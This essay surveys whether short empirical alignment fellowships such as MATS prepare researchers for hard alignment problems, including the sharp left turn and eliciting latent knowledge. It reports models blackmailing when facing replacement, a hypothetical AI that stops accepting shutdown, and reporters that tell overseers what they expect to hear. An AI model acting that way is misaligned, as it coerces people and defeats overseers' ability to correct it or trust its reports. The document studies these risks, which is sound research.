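# Whether Empirical Alignment Apprenticeships Prepare Researchers for the Hard Parts of Alignment

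## Alignment apprenticeships and the question about them

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people want. This is difficult partly because developers train large language models rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule. They score a model's outputs on a vast number of examples and adjust its internal numbers so that higher-scoring outputs become more likely. A model can score well in training and still have learned something its developers didn't intend, and nobody may notice until it encounters a situation that its training didn't cover. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a test of this sort on its *Alignment Science Blog*. Junior researchers put 16 leading models into simulated companies, where the models could send emails on their own and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict of goals, models from several developers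 resorted to harmful acts, including blackmail.

Those junior researchers were on an *alignment apprenticeship*, a programme in which a newcomer does alignment research under an experienced researcher, usually for two to twelve months. Organisers tend to call these programmes fellowships. They seem to be the default way for researchers to enter the field, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have published about hiring.

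The typical apprentice runs a *short-cycle empirical project*, a study of existing AI models in which experiments give results in hours or days and the write-up is done within months. Another group of Anthropic's fellows, for instance, had a "teacher" model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, and it came to prefer owls too. The effect survived careful filtering of the data, but it appeared only when the teacher and student shared the same base model. A small training run can settle whether the effect depends on a shared base model.

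People disagree about whether work like this prepares anyone for the deepest problems in alignment, and their disagreement depends on a distinction between two aims.

### Narrow and ambitious alignment

*Narrow alignment* means making particular AI systems behave as intended on tasks where people can check success. One example is blocking jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help its developer trained it to refuse. One Anthropic fellow developed a method that blocks whole classes of jailbreaks using only a handful of example attacks. Researchers can check whether it works by writing new attacks of the same class and counting how many get through.

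*Ambitious alignment* means ensuring that AI far more capable than people reliably does what they want, including where they cannot check it. Suppose an AI system much better at research than any human writes a plan for training its successor and assures its developers that the plan is safe. Experts find no fault in the plan, but they might well have found none in a bad plan either, since the AI understands the subject better than they do. Trying the plan on smaller models would help somewhat, but the first full test would still be the successor itself.

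This example is close to the field's actual plans. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the apprenticeship programme MATS, discussed those plans in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026), an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said that, measured by money and people, the field mostly backs building an AI system just good enough to speed up alignment research more than it speeds up AI development in general. The system then does much of the remaining work, or as Kidd put it, "you're getting AIs to do your homework". He also reported a strong camp that expects this never to work, because a system strong enough to be useful would already be dangerous. Kidd thinks AI coding tools have shown otherwise for software engineering, though he granted that this would not satisfy people who think alignment takes serious research taste.

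The same research topic can involve both aims. Anthropic's job description for its fellows lists projects on *scalable oversight*, techniques for keeping models helpful and honest even once they surpass people in various domains. That goal is ambitious, but an experiment that a fellow can finish in four months will use today's models, and usually tasks that somebody knows how to score. People disagree about what we can infer from the results about models whose work nobody can score. A *hard part* of alignment is a problem that ambitious alignment must solve and that success on checkable tasks does not solve. Researchers disagree about which problems qualify.

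### One apprenticeship, from application to write-up

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, founded as SERI MATS) is the apprenticeship programme with the best-documented alumni. It has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021 and moved to three cohorts a year in 2026.

In the most recent round, which closed in September 2026, MATS asked applicants for their background, the names of two referees and a few written answers, and gave them a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants choose among seven tracks, including "Empirical" and "Theory". Those who advance in the empirical track take one or two standardised assessments of research taste and technical skill. The coding assessment lasts three to five hours. They then apply to *streams*, which are research agendas with one or more mentors. Mentors interview the candidates they like, often set them a work test, and rank them. A matching process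 combines the mentors' rankings with the applicants' own.

One applicant to an earlier round logged about 22 hours on the application process, including 13 on questions for particular streams, and did not get an offer (yeedrag, 2025, *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*). The same post gives an acceptance rate of roughly 5 to 8 per cent, based partly on hearsay.

The summer 2026 cohort was MATS's largest to that date, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to its *Summer 2026*. It ran for 12 weeks from June through August, mostly in Berkeley and London. Each fellow received a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 budget for computing power to run AI experiments, along with housing, meals and travel. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS has raised the stipend to $19,200, and technical fellows can spend up to $16,000 a month on computing power.

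The first weeks vary by stream. The biggest grouping, which MATS calls the "megastream", opens with a session at which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects. Fellows get about a week to try some out before they state their preferences, and the organisers assign projects in the second week. In another stream, the mentor proposes several projects but welcomes counter-proposals. The mentors of a cybersecurity stream set the direction and leave the tactics to the fellow.

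From then on the fellow works full time on the project and meets the mentor for at least an hour a week, with messages in between. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS staff member who tracks progress and helps when the work gets stuck. About halfway through, fellows write a Research Plan. According to MATS's *Program Overview*, the plan in the winter 2024–25 round had to state the project's threat model (which danger it addresses), its theory of change (how the result would reduce that danger) and its deliverables. Every fellow therefore has to explain in writing, at least once, why the project matters. At the end the fellows present their results at a symposium.

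About three quarters of MATS fellows go on to a funded extension of six to twelve months, in which they work more independently. In the megastream, the project often becomes a paper during the extension, with the fellow as first or joint first author. A fellow who gets the extension spends nine to fifteen months in all, which is long enough to attempt something that would not fit into a summer, although both critics and defenders speak of programmes of a few months.

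### Other programmes

Four other programmes show the range. Anthropic runs its own Fellows programme. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs Astra and sets out the terms in *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*. London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs puts participants into teams. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is part-time and remote. The table gives the terms of each programme's current or latest round, except for SPAR's written reports, which come from 2025.

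| Programme | Length | Where mentors work | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS (summer 2026) | 12 weeks, full time; extension of 6–12 months for most | Anthropic, UK AI Security Institute, Redwood Research and others | Research Plan and symposium talk; often a paper later |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months, full time | Anthropic | A public output, such as a paper |
| Constellation's Astra, empirical stream | September 2026 to February 2027, full time | Constellation's partner organisations | A research project agreed with the mentor |
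| LASR Labs | 13 weeks, full time, in teams of 3–4 | Google DeepMind, UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and others | A submitted academic paper |
| SPAR (spring 2026) | 3 months, usually 5–20 hours a week | Google DeepMind, RAND, universities and others | Midterm and final report; a Demo Day |

SPAR made the two reports compulsory because it wants "legible outputs" from every project, according to *Mentor*, a 2025 listing for recruiting its mentors. SPAR's *Apps now open for Spring 2026* asks mentors for research experience on the level of a late PhD student or a MATS scholar, so an apprentice in MATS can be qualified to mentor in SPAR.

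In most of these programmes, newcomers work on a problem that someone else found. Anthropic's mentors pitch their ideas, and fellows choose and shape one of them. Astra works similarly. LASR is the most explicit about what this leaves out. Its organisers write that learning to tell which projects are promising is difficult and often takes many years, and they give participants one week, "week 0", to practise on a handful of candidate projects. Participants spend the other twelve weeks carrying one out. This is a sensible way to get a paper written in three months, but it gives apprentices far more practice at answering questions than at choosing them.

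### How many people this concerns

The usual figure is 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows in 2026. It appears to come from Kairos, which runs AI safety talent programmes. Its co-director Topaz and three co-authors gave the figure in April 2026 in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, where they also counted more than 20 research fellowships launched over the past few years. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* repeats it as the number of fellows expected to finish in 2026.

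The figure seems fine as an order of magnitude, but it calls for some caution. It is a forecast from early in the year, and the post that contains it argues that the field now lacks generalists more than researchers, an argument that a large number of researchers would support. The total probably also includes policy researchers who never work with models. But the people at Kairos run such programmes and had talked to about 30 senior leaders in the field, so they were well placed to guess.

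Even if all three of MATS's 2026 cohorts had been as large as the summer one, they would have totaled 360 people, less than a fifth of the estimate. Much of what is known about former apprentices concerns people who went through MATS, and they are not a random sample of all apprentices.

Programmes have far more applicants than places. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports acceptance rates below 3 per cent at many programmes, based on its author's unpublished research. When so few applicants get in, the taste of the people who select them starts to shape the field.

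### Two claims and three questions

The description of one MATS stream shows what people are arguing about. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind who has mentored about 60 MATS scholars, studies the internal workings of models. His method for choosing problems is to ask what stands between the present and a good outcome by the time AI reaches human-level generality, and then to keep those problems that researchers can make headway on with today's models. To a defender this is plain good sense, because you learn little from a problem that never answers back. A critic will want to know what was in the pile that he set aside. (MATS has room for the other pile too. Its summer cohort included a stream on the conditions under which people can justifiably trust an AI system, for applicants strong in both philosophy and mathematics.)

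Defenders claim that short empirical projects under a good mentor build judgement that researchers can later use on the deepest problems of alignment. Critics claim that the same programmes select and train people to avoid those problems.

Put like that, the two sides seem to give opposite answers to one question. In fact there are three questions here, and people often run them together:

1. Do apprentices gain skill as researchers?
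2. Does that skill serve on the hard parts?
3. Do the apprentices ever turn to the hard parts?

A programme can teach research skills well and still fail because its graduates never work on the hard parts of alignment. Suppose an apprentice arrives able to code and leaves able to design a clean experiment, spot a flawed result and write up her work. A company hires her to test its next model for jailbreaks, and ten years later she is still doing that job well. Her skills might have been useful on a hard part, but nobody will know because she never worked on one. Another graduate could go straight to a hard part and bring habits that don't work there, such as adjusting a method until its score improves, when the problem has no score.

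Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. Over 65 per cent of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their fellowship, which suggests skill, but each paper is the result of a fellow and a mentor working together. Arthur Conmy, another MATS mentor, says in his stream's description that he enjoys being closely involved and finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch to execute fast. With a mentor like this, a fellow could produce a good paper by working quickly while the mentor set the direction. One would have to see the fellow work alone to learn whether she has gained judgement.

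It is harder to observe whether the skill helps with the hard parts, because that requires some agreement on what those parts are and what progress on them would look like. Career records are the most direct evidence of whether apprentices go on to work on the hard parts, but only if they describe the work in enough detail. MATS reports that 75 per cent of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, which could describe both the jailbreak tester and someone who has spent years on the problem of the successor's plan.

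As a claim about the hard parts, the defenders' claim holds only if the answer to all three questions is yes for at least some apprentices. Even if one answer is firmly no, the programmes would not be a waste of money, because narrow alignment is worth having for its own sake. For example, the fellow's method against jailbreaks became a key part of the safeguards on models that Anthropic has released to the public.

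## What counts as a hard part of alignment

Much of the argument over apprenticeships depends on which problems count as the hard parts. If alignment is hard because there are many engineering faults to fix, an apprentice who finds and fixes one is already practising the hard part. But if it is hard because nobody knows what "human values" refers to, she could fix faults for years without practising the hard part.

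### Abilities that outrun good behaviour

An AI trained on a wide range of tasks picks up abilities, as well as habits its developers wanted, such as letting people switch it off. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares argued that the abilities will carry over to new situations much further than the habits will. Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations, calls problems like this the "hard bits" of alignment.

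Soares argues that many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate thinking, because the same logic and arithmetic apply to all of them. An AI that has learned those lessons can use them in fields it never trained on. He sees nothing comparable that pulls its goals towards what its developers want, since accurate thinking is useful for almost any goal. He therefore expects a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI becomes very capable in fields such as bioengineering while its good behaviour fails to keep up.

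His precedent is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and hunger and sexual desire led them to do that well enough. Humans eventually became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, but they didn't make it their goal, and they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing.

Soares then imagines a company whose AIs learn inside video games. The AIs let certain characters remove them from a game, don't strip-mine in Minecraft, and answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one of the AIs takes the sharp left turn. It can now work out that it will achieve little if someone switches it off, and the training that taught it to accept shutdown stops working.

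If Soares is right, an apprentice can learn very little about the hard part from good behaviour in today's models. He expects AIs to score better and better on measures of alignment before the turn, and he wrote in advance that this wouldn't reassure him. He admits that this makes his claim hard to test, since he thinks people have already seen most of the evidence that would give early warning. He said a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and perhaps so could AIs passing certain thresholds of ability without a turn, though he couldn't say which thresholds.

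The evolutionary precedent is also a single case. Unlike natural selection, developers can foresee the problem and adjust the training, and Soares grants that this improves the odds. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, presents the opposing argument that alignment generalises further than abilities do. It attributes part of the disagreement to how much autonomy and supervision each side expects the AI to have, and it mostly favours the pessimistic view.

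Soares compares the problem to mastering any other scientific field and doesn't think it is extraordinarily difficult. He complains that hardly anyone is trying to solve it. In a follow-up post reviewing the field's research plans, he wrote that most newcomers take up research that has little to do with the hard bits. He thinks many of them study some local phenomenon of current models and call it alignment.

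Soares made an exception for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, which Neel Nanda mentors at MATS. He endorses the work, but he thinks it would solve the hard problem only under three conditions. The tools would have to keep working on the concepts of an AI that had taken the turn, the AI's design would have to be unusually easy to aim at a chosen goal, and researchers would have to understand the AI well enough to do the aiming. He would count researchers who set out to achieve that as working on the central problem, so an apprentice in interpretability can qualify if their project has that goal.

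### Concepts that nobody has yet

Suppose a smoker says she wants to quit but buys another packet, and would give up one of these two wishes if she thought about it for long enough. An AI that is supposed to serve her values needs some way to tell whether to go by what she says, what she does, or what she would want after reflection, and nobody has a definition of "values" that settles this.

For some researchers, gaps like this are the hard part. One of them, who writes under the name TsviBT, has spent about a decade on such problems. TsviBT's *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025) calls the field "pre-paradigm", meaning that nobody is close to knowing how to go about finding a solution. A newcomer can't prepare by reading up on the open problems, because the field has failed to state them ("There's no list").

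In the comments under the post, TsviBT compares the task to reaching the moon from Ancient Greece. In this analogy, most current alignment research is like drawing nicer sketches of the moon with the naked eye. Some interpretability might be like learning to grind stone, which could one day lead to telescopes. Theoretical work on the nature of agents is like early mathematics, which led to calculus, but only after a very long time. TsviBT presents this as one person's advice and acknowledges giving no evidence for it, but also thinks the sketch-like research is worth having because it helps other people see the risks.

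In *The Plan*, John Wentworth (2025) agrees that the concepts are missing but thinks he has found a place to start. He wants to understand what agents and abstractions are well enough that interpretability keeps working on new systems. Researchers could then look inside an AI, find its concept of whatever they want it to pursue, and direct the AI toward it.

This works only if the AI has a concept that matches theirs. Wentworth's favourite evidence that it might have one is a box of gas. Each time two molecules collide, any uncertainty about their velocities multiplies, so an observer soon loses track of every molecule. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain useful for prediction. That holds for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because it is a fact about the gas. If enough concepts are like this, very different minds will share them.

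Wentworth and his collaborator have some mathematics for such cases. It describes which information survives over long distances, but much less about how a mind represents that information. He says it is wide open how neural networks store such concepts. One reader replied that ideas like love and humour may depend on the kind of mind that has them. If so, a theory built on gases could succeed and still fail to capture human values.

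Most apprentices get their question from a mentor. If TsviBT is right, this lets them skip the main difficulty, because anyone who can state the question properly has already done much of the work.

### Answers that nobody can check

Some problems are easy to state but hard to solve because people can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work.

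An AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch through cameras. Part of the AI, the *predictor*, forecasts what the cameras will show if the AI takes a given action. To forecast well, the predictor probably has to keep track of what is actually happening in the vault, including things off camera. ARC calls this *latent knowledge*. To access it, people train a second part, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

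They train the reporter on thousands of episodes in which they feel sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do well:

- A *direct translator* finds what the predictor has registered about the diamond and puts it into words.
- A *human simulator* works out what the cameras show and gives the answer that a person would give after watching.

The direct translator and the human simulator agree on ordinary episodes. But if a thief puts a screen showing the diamond on its pedestal in front of the camera, they give different answers about whether the diamond is still there. The direct translator answers "no", and the human simulator answers "yes".

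More labelled episodes would not fix this, because the labels record what a person concludes from the cameras. Let *s* be what really happens in the vault, *c(s)* what the cameras show, and *h(c(s))* the answer a person gives after watching. Every label is *h(c(s))*, and the human simulator computes exactly that. As Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, points out, it gets every training question right because it reproduces the labelling process. Its training error therefore stays at zero however many episodes are added. The direct translator gives the true answer, which matches the label only when the person was right. If a screen episode gets into the training data, the person labels it "yes", and training penalises the direct translator for giving the true answer.

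Instead of only watching the cameras, people could stage a theft, open the vault and label what they find. Those labels would expose a reporter that relies only on the cameras, but not one that predicts what people would conclude from all their checks, including inspections. That second reporter would fail on the first theft that gets past both the cameras and the inspections. Better checks catch more thefts, but the resulting labels still can't reward the reporter for reporting a theft that the checks miss.

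*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* explains that the human simulator, often misread as a liar, reasons its way to an answer much as a person would and isn't trying to look good. The problem can therefore arise even if the AI isn't scheming. *Prizes for ELK proposals* adds that the problem looks worst when the AI's concepts differ severely from people's. Translating between the two could then take a huge amount of work, and imitating a person might take the reporter much less.

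The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest for solutions in early 2022. *ELK prize results* reports that 32 of the 197 proposals won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. One family of proposals suggested that training could penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's state barely changes. Suppose the thief raises the screen in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until it goes up between two camera frames. Almost nothing changes in the vault from one attempt to the next, but the human simulator abruptly switches from "stolen" to "safe". ARC answered that a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" would then change the state only slightly but describe a very different world, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

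ARC awarded prizes to proposals that got past the counterexamples it had already listed, then described how each family of proposals could still fail. The contest took about two months, so conceptual research can have short cycles too.

ARC wants a method that works even in the worst case, which engineers rarely demand. Several independent cameras might well be enough for a good while, and ARC agrees that adding them is sensible. But it is unwilling to rely on them, partly because they may fail against a sophisticated enough system, and partly because it thinks that continually adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is dangerous.

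Soares raises a different objection, that even a working reporter might stop working during the sharp left turn. The AI could develop concepts that the reporter can't interpret, much as a brain scanner that worked on apes might fail on a human doing abstract mathematics. If the reporter became as capable as the AI, people would have to keep it honest through its own sharp left turn.

### What a probe project reaches

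An apprentice could work on this theme in a summer by training a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Suppose she trains a language model to give wrong answers whenever a particular name appears in the question. She records its activations on easy questions and trains a probe on them to tell true statements from false ones. She then tests the probe on harder questions that include the name, and finds that it often identifies the truth when the model answers wrongly. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) similarly extends ARC's approach to real models.

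This work addresses part of the vault problem. It shows that a model can carry information that its answers leave out, and that a simple tool can sometimes recover it. It also gives some evidence on whether a probe trained on easy questions works on harder ones.

But the apprentice has an answer key for every question, because she needs one to score the probe. In her dataset, what is true and what she believes never differ, so her probe may be tracking either, and she can't tell which from her results. She has separated the truth from what the model says, but the vault problem requires separating it from what people would believe. The project also assumes that the model's concepts match hers, which is reasonable for school arithmetic but much less reasonable for an AI that understands the vault better than its owners do.

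In a 2026 project, fellows from MATS and Anthropic got closer to the difficulty by studying ways to get truthful answers on tasks beyond human supervision. Some methods train on easy tasks in the hope that honesty carries over to hard ones, and others train without outside labels. The fellows identified three challenges for such methods, built datasets to test them, and tried some new combinations. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that no technique did reliably well on all three challenges. Short projects can evidently get close enough to this hard part to show that the current tools don't solve it.

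### Engineering, and handing the problem over

Some researchers doubt that alignment has a single deep obstacle. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) argues that most fields, such as aviation and nuclear power, become safe by adding precautions one at a time and patching the gaps. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, said that safeguards can evolve step by step along with the models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood Research, gave the reason in the same article: "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He expects no new model to gain a decisive advantage, because models are expensive to build and progress has been smooth.

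If they are right, an apprenticeship is about the best training possible, because a fellow who spends three months finding a fault, fixing it and checking the fix is doing a small piece of the field's work. The smooth progress also counts somewhat against Soares, who said he might change his mind if abilities grew without a sharp left turn.

The argument for iteration depends on people noticing when they have failed. When an aeroplane crashes, investigators know something went wrong. In the vault example, if the thief puts up a good enough screen, the owners still see a diamond and move on to the next version. Iteration could therefore remove many faults but leave the ones nobody can see.

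Ryan Kidd described a related strategy, which is to hand the hard parts to AIs that do research. Many copies of an AI would produce arguments, experiments and proposed methods, and people would check the work and use what survives to align the next, more capable AI. This is appealing because checking is often easier than discovering. For example, a student can sometimes follow a proof line by line even if they could never have found it.

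*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* suggests that AI could contribute millions of person-years of work this way within a few years. People would still plan, supervise and repeatedly check the work, and the author isn't comfortable with AI aligning itself unsupervised. Wentworth expects people to remain the bottleneck because they must understand the subject well enough to tell progress from slop.

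His objection raises the same problem as the vault example, with a research proposal in place of the diamond and reviewers in place of the cameras. If the AI learned from reviewers' verdicts, it may have learned to write what reviewers accept. This does little harm when a proof or a repeatable experiment can settle whether the proposal is right. It matters most for proposals such as a plan for training a more capable successor, which nobody can fully test in advance.

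So if people handed the problem over to AI, they would still face the hard part of judging research they could not have done themselves. Apprentices do practise judging research, but mostly on work whose errors are discovered. The next section covers how far AI has already got with research.

### A test for projects

One test of whether a project touches a hard part of alignment is whether its result would still matter if the system could fool its evaluators. The Anthropic fellow's jailbreak defence rightly fails this test, because its success is measured by counting attacks that people could recognise. The test gives the wrong answer for two less obvious projects.

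The fellows' study of tasks beyond supervision passes the test. If no technique is reliable when researchers hold the answer key, nobody should rely on one when the system can fool them. But if one technique had done well on every dataset, the study would have failed the test, because good scores from a system that can fool researchers prove little. The project would have been the same in every other way. The test depends on the result, which a mentor choosing a project in week one doesn't have yet.

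The other project comes from Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who described it in an exchange with Soares. They trained an image classifier on faces with words written on them, where the expression and the word always agreed, so a label could refer to either. They then gave it unlabelled images in which the two disagreed, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. The classifier had to detect that two rules fitted its training labels and query a person about which one they meant.

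This project fails the test because its method ends by asking a person to label the ambiguous cases. In the vault, the ambiguous case is the one in which the person sees a diamond and gives the wrong answer. Soares also called asking for labels a shallow idea, though one still worth implementing. But the project does deal with two rules that fit the same labels, which is exactly what makes the vault difficult. An apprentice who had built this classifier would understand the human simulator faster than one who had spent the summer on jailbreaks, and the test doesn't measure that. Armstrong similarly says that practical experiments had already improved his team's theoretical understanding.

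The test is also too easy for theoretical work to pass. A theorem about gases holds regardless of whether anyone is being deceived, so it passes even if it never helps to align anything. And because the test is about deception, it fits the vault case better than Soares's worry about goals or the smoker case.

### How much remained in 2026

Several researchers became much more optimistic around the start of 2026. Transformer reported that Garriga-Alonso had quit his AI safety job in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

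Part of the reason is that language models get a good grasp of human values from human writing, which researchers in 2019 weren't sure an AI could ever acquire. Soares had already discounted this sort of evidence in 2022, because the early humans in his analogy could have learned all about genetic fitness and still not cared about it.

Researchers who work on these methods daily were more guarded. Leike said the field was still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, called overseeing systems smarter than humans the crucial problem and said nobody had yet seen how current methods would perform. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that basic oversight methods had worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are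 far beyond human ability. So even researchers who favour iteration agreed that they had yet to face the vault problem, or something close to it.

The risk percentages in this debate are poor measures of technical difficulty. Greenblatt has written that the risk could fall to 7 per cent given international coordination and heavy investment in safety, but that estimate is largely a forecast about politics. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation.

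*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* tries to measure how hard the work is, using a scale by Chris Olah of Anthropic that runs from "trivial" through steam engines, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to "impossible". (P versus NP is an open problem in mathematics about whether every answer that is quick to check is also quick to find.) It estimates that alignment has taken 3,600 to 27,000 person-years so far, compared with 15,000 to 30,000 for making steam engines safe and about 3.5 million for rocketry up to the end of Apollo. It places alignment above steam engines and probably below Apollo, and guesses that the work is 10 to 20 per cent done. Most of the underlying figures came from AI chatbots, whose answers varied widely, so the percentage deserves little weight.

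According to the essay, to put alignment in the same class as P versus NP, one would have to believe that much of today's work won't carry over to superhuman AI, and that success needs some abstract advance that few people, if any, are working on. The author doubts both claims. TsviBT holds views close to both, and would presumably say that almost none of the work has been done.

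## Research judgement and the case that short projects teach it

An apprentice who spends a summer running experiments will almost certainly get better at running them. The dispute is about whether this also teaches *research judgement*, the ability to choose problems, design tests, interpret results and know when to stop or change course. *Research taste* is the part of judgement used to decide which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. Judgement is hard to teach partly because researchers discover some mistakes within an hour and others only after years, if at all.

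### Six abilities and how soon they get feedback

Neel Nanda, the MATS mentor from Google DeepMind, wrote a series of posts in 2025 about how he does research. He sorts skills by how long a researcher waits for feedback. The wait is minutes to hours for writing, running and debugging experiments, weeks for deciding what to prioritise and when to change direction, and months for coming up with good research ideas. He tells newcomers to learn the fast skills first and add the slow ones gradually.

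Nanda is describing empirical work on today's models. Someone who works on missing concepts, as TsviBT does, would add two abilities with even slower feedback: forming new concepts, and working for months on a problem without results. The table illustrates all six abilities using the apprentice who trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones. The feedback times in the last three rows are rough guesses.

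| Ability | A decision that depends on it | When she learns whether she was right |
|---|---|---|
| Running experiments | How to record the model's activations | Minutes to hours |
| Designing tests | Which questions would show that the probe tracks truth and not something else | Hours to days |
| Reading results sceptically | Whether a score of 90 per cent means what she hopes | Days if somebody checks, possibly never if nobody does |
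| Choosing problems | Whether to work on probes at all | Months to years |
| Forming concepts | What it should mean for a model to "know" something | Years, usually after other people have tried to use the concept |
| Staying with a barren problem | Whether to continue after eight months without a result | When somebody solves it or shows that it has no solution |

Reading results takes longer to learn than it seems, because the plot that appears the same afternoon doesn't show an apprentice whether she has read it correctly. Suppose the true statements in her dataset happen to be slightly longer than the false ones. Her probe learns to detect length and scores 90 per cent, and she moves on. Nanda's post *My research process key mindsets truth seeking* warns that researchers who aren't sceptical enough don't notice it: "It just feels like doing research." If her mentor asks about sentence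 length at their weekly meeting, she finds in days an error she might otherwise have carried into her next three projects.

She gets much less practice at choosing problems. In twelve weeks she sees how one project turns out, but never how the ones she turned down would have gone. In most programmes she also picks from a mentor's list, so part of the credit or blame belongs to the mentor.

Persistence is harder still to learn from experience. A researcher who gives up in month eight won't find out that the answer would have come in month nine. Programmes that end with a symposium talk give her no practice at persisting, although MATS's extension might give her a little. Nanda finds that people generally become convinced of their ideas well before their intuitions are any good, so stubbornness alone doesn't help either.

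In 2024, MATS staff interviewed 31 senior people in AI safety about the talent they needed. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, yams, Jones and colleagues described three types of researcher. *Connectors* are strong conceptual thinkers who link theory with experiments. *Iterators* make progress within an existing research agenda. *Amplifiers* make other researchers more productive, for example by managing them. According to a machine-generated summary of the report, connectors need long periods of study and debate to develop, while iterators and amplifiers are easier to train on the job.

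The abilities with slow feedback mostly belong to the connector, and employers mainly wanted other abilities. Safety teams at the large AI companies ranked iterators first and amplifiers second, while growing organisations of 10 to 30 people ranked amplifiers first and iterators second. Even for independent research, iterators ranked above connectors. About 18 months later, Ryan Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that amplifiers were now the field's low-hanging fruit. These are hiring preferences, and a team can need more iterators this year even if the field as a whole lacks connectors.

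### The case in four premises

Defenders of apprenticeships rarely lay out their argument in steps, but it seems to need four:

1. Researchers learn judgement from outcomes. They make a decision, see what happens and adjust.
2. Short projects give a newcomer more outcomes than long ones.
3. Judgement learned on short projects carries over to the hard parts of alignment.
4. People can move to harder problems later.

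If all four hold, someone who wants to work on the hard parts should probably start with short projects.

Nanda supports the first premise by comparing a researcher's intuition to a neural network that starts out badly and needs a lot of varied training data. Researchers working alone get little of it, so he recommends finding a mentor, whose answers work like labelled examples. The apprentice should predict what the mentor will say before asking. If the prediction is wrong, she should find out what the mentor noticed that she missed.

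The second premise is mostly arithmetic. If an experiment takes one working day, a researcher can run about 60 in a twelve-week programme, while someone who spends those weeks trying to define "values" may get no clear result. But nearly all of the 60 results would be lessons in designing and running experiments, and perhaps one would be a lesson in choosing a problem. The results also have to be accurate to be worth learning from. Psychologists call settings with prompt and accurate feedback *kind*, and settings where feedback is missing, late or misleading *wicked*, and alignment research contains both.

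The third premise is plausible for some habits. To find out whether her probe tracks truth or sentence length, the apprentice has to think of a second explanation that fits her data and look for a case where the two explanations predict different results. ARC's researchers did the same when they imagined a screen in front of the vault's camera to distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. Nanda thinks good judgement is fairly general, so getting better at one part tends to help with the others. He also warns that taste from other fields often transfers poorly and can bring bad habits with it. These two views are consistent if experiments on current models and conceptual work on alignment are close enough to count as one field, which critics deny.

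The case for short projects becomes stronger when we compare them with theoretical work. A theorist can make a mistake early in an argument and build on it for five years, because her colleagues share her assumptions and no failed experiment reveals the error. For example, a theorist who had built a research agenda in 2019 on the assumption that AI would never grasp human values would have had to look at a language model to find out that she was wrong.

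*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes this kind of failure in research done by AI. The results look compelling but contain critical errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, so everyone is confident that a system is aligned when it isn't. The paper distinguishes this from cases where researchers find no solution and know it. Human theorists can fail in the same way, so even a committed theorist has a reason to spend some time with real models.

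However, theorists get feedback too. They can find a flaw in a proof the same afternoon, and the entrants in ARC's contest soon met counterexamples. Experiments on real models can also correct only the beliefs they bear on, and good behaviour in today's models can't refute Soares's sharp left turn hypothesis. This version of the case therefore supports the fairly modest rule that theorists should test their claims on current models where they can. They could do that without spending years on short projects.

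### Moving to harder problems later

Premise four is easy to accept as written, since a former apprentice is free to take up the vault problem at 35. But the case also requires that starting later be at least as good as starting early.

A newcomer who goes straight to a hard part of alignment may have nothing to show after two years, and then she has trouble getting a salary, a mentor or an honest opinion of her work. If she has published several solid experiments first, funders have some reason to trust her with a risky project, and she has a job to return to if it fails.

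If connectors develop through long study and debate, an apprentice who spends five years testing jailbreak defences has mostly postponed that work, and she may run out of time. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) put results from *TasteVal*, their test of how well AI models design experiments, into an existing forecasting model, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive, and the exact dates are too uncertain to plan a career around. But a researcher who starts in 2026 and plans to reach the hard parts in 2031 is assuming that both median dates are too early.

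Short timelines greatly weaken the argument that apprentices can move to the hard parts of alignment later. They don't clearly favour starting with theory, though, because a line of theory that needs twenty years would also be too late. Whether former apprentices actually move to the hard parts is a separate question, which depends on incentives, habits and who entered the programmes.

### Whether judgement can be measured

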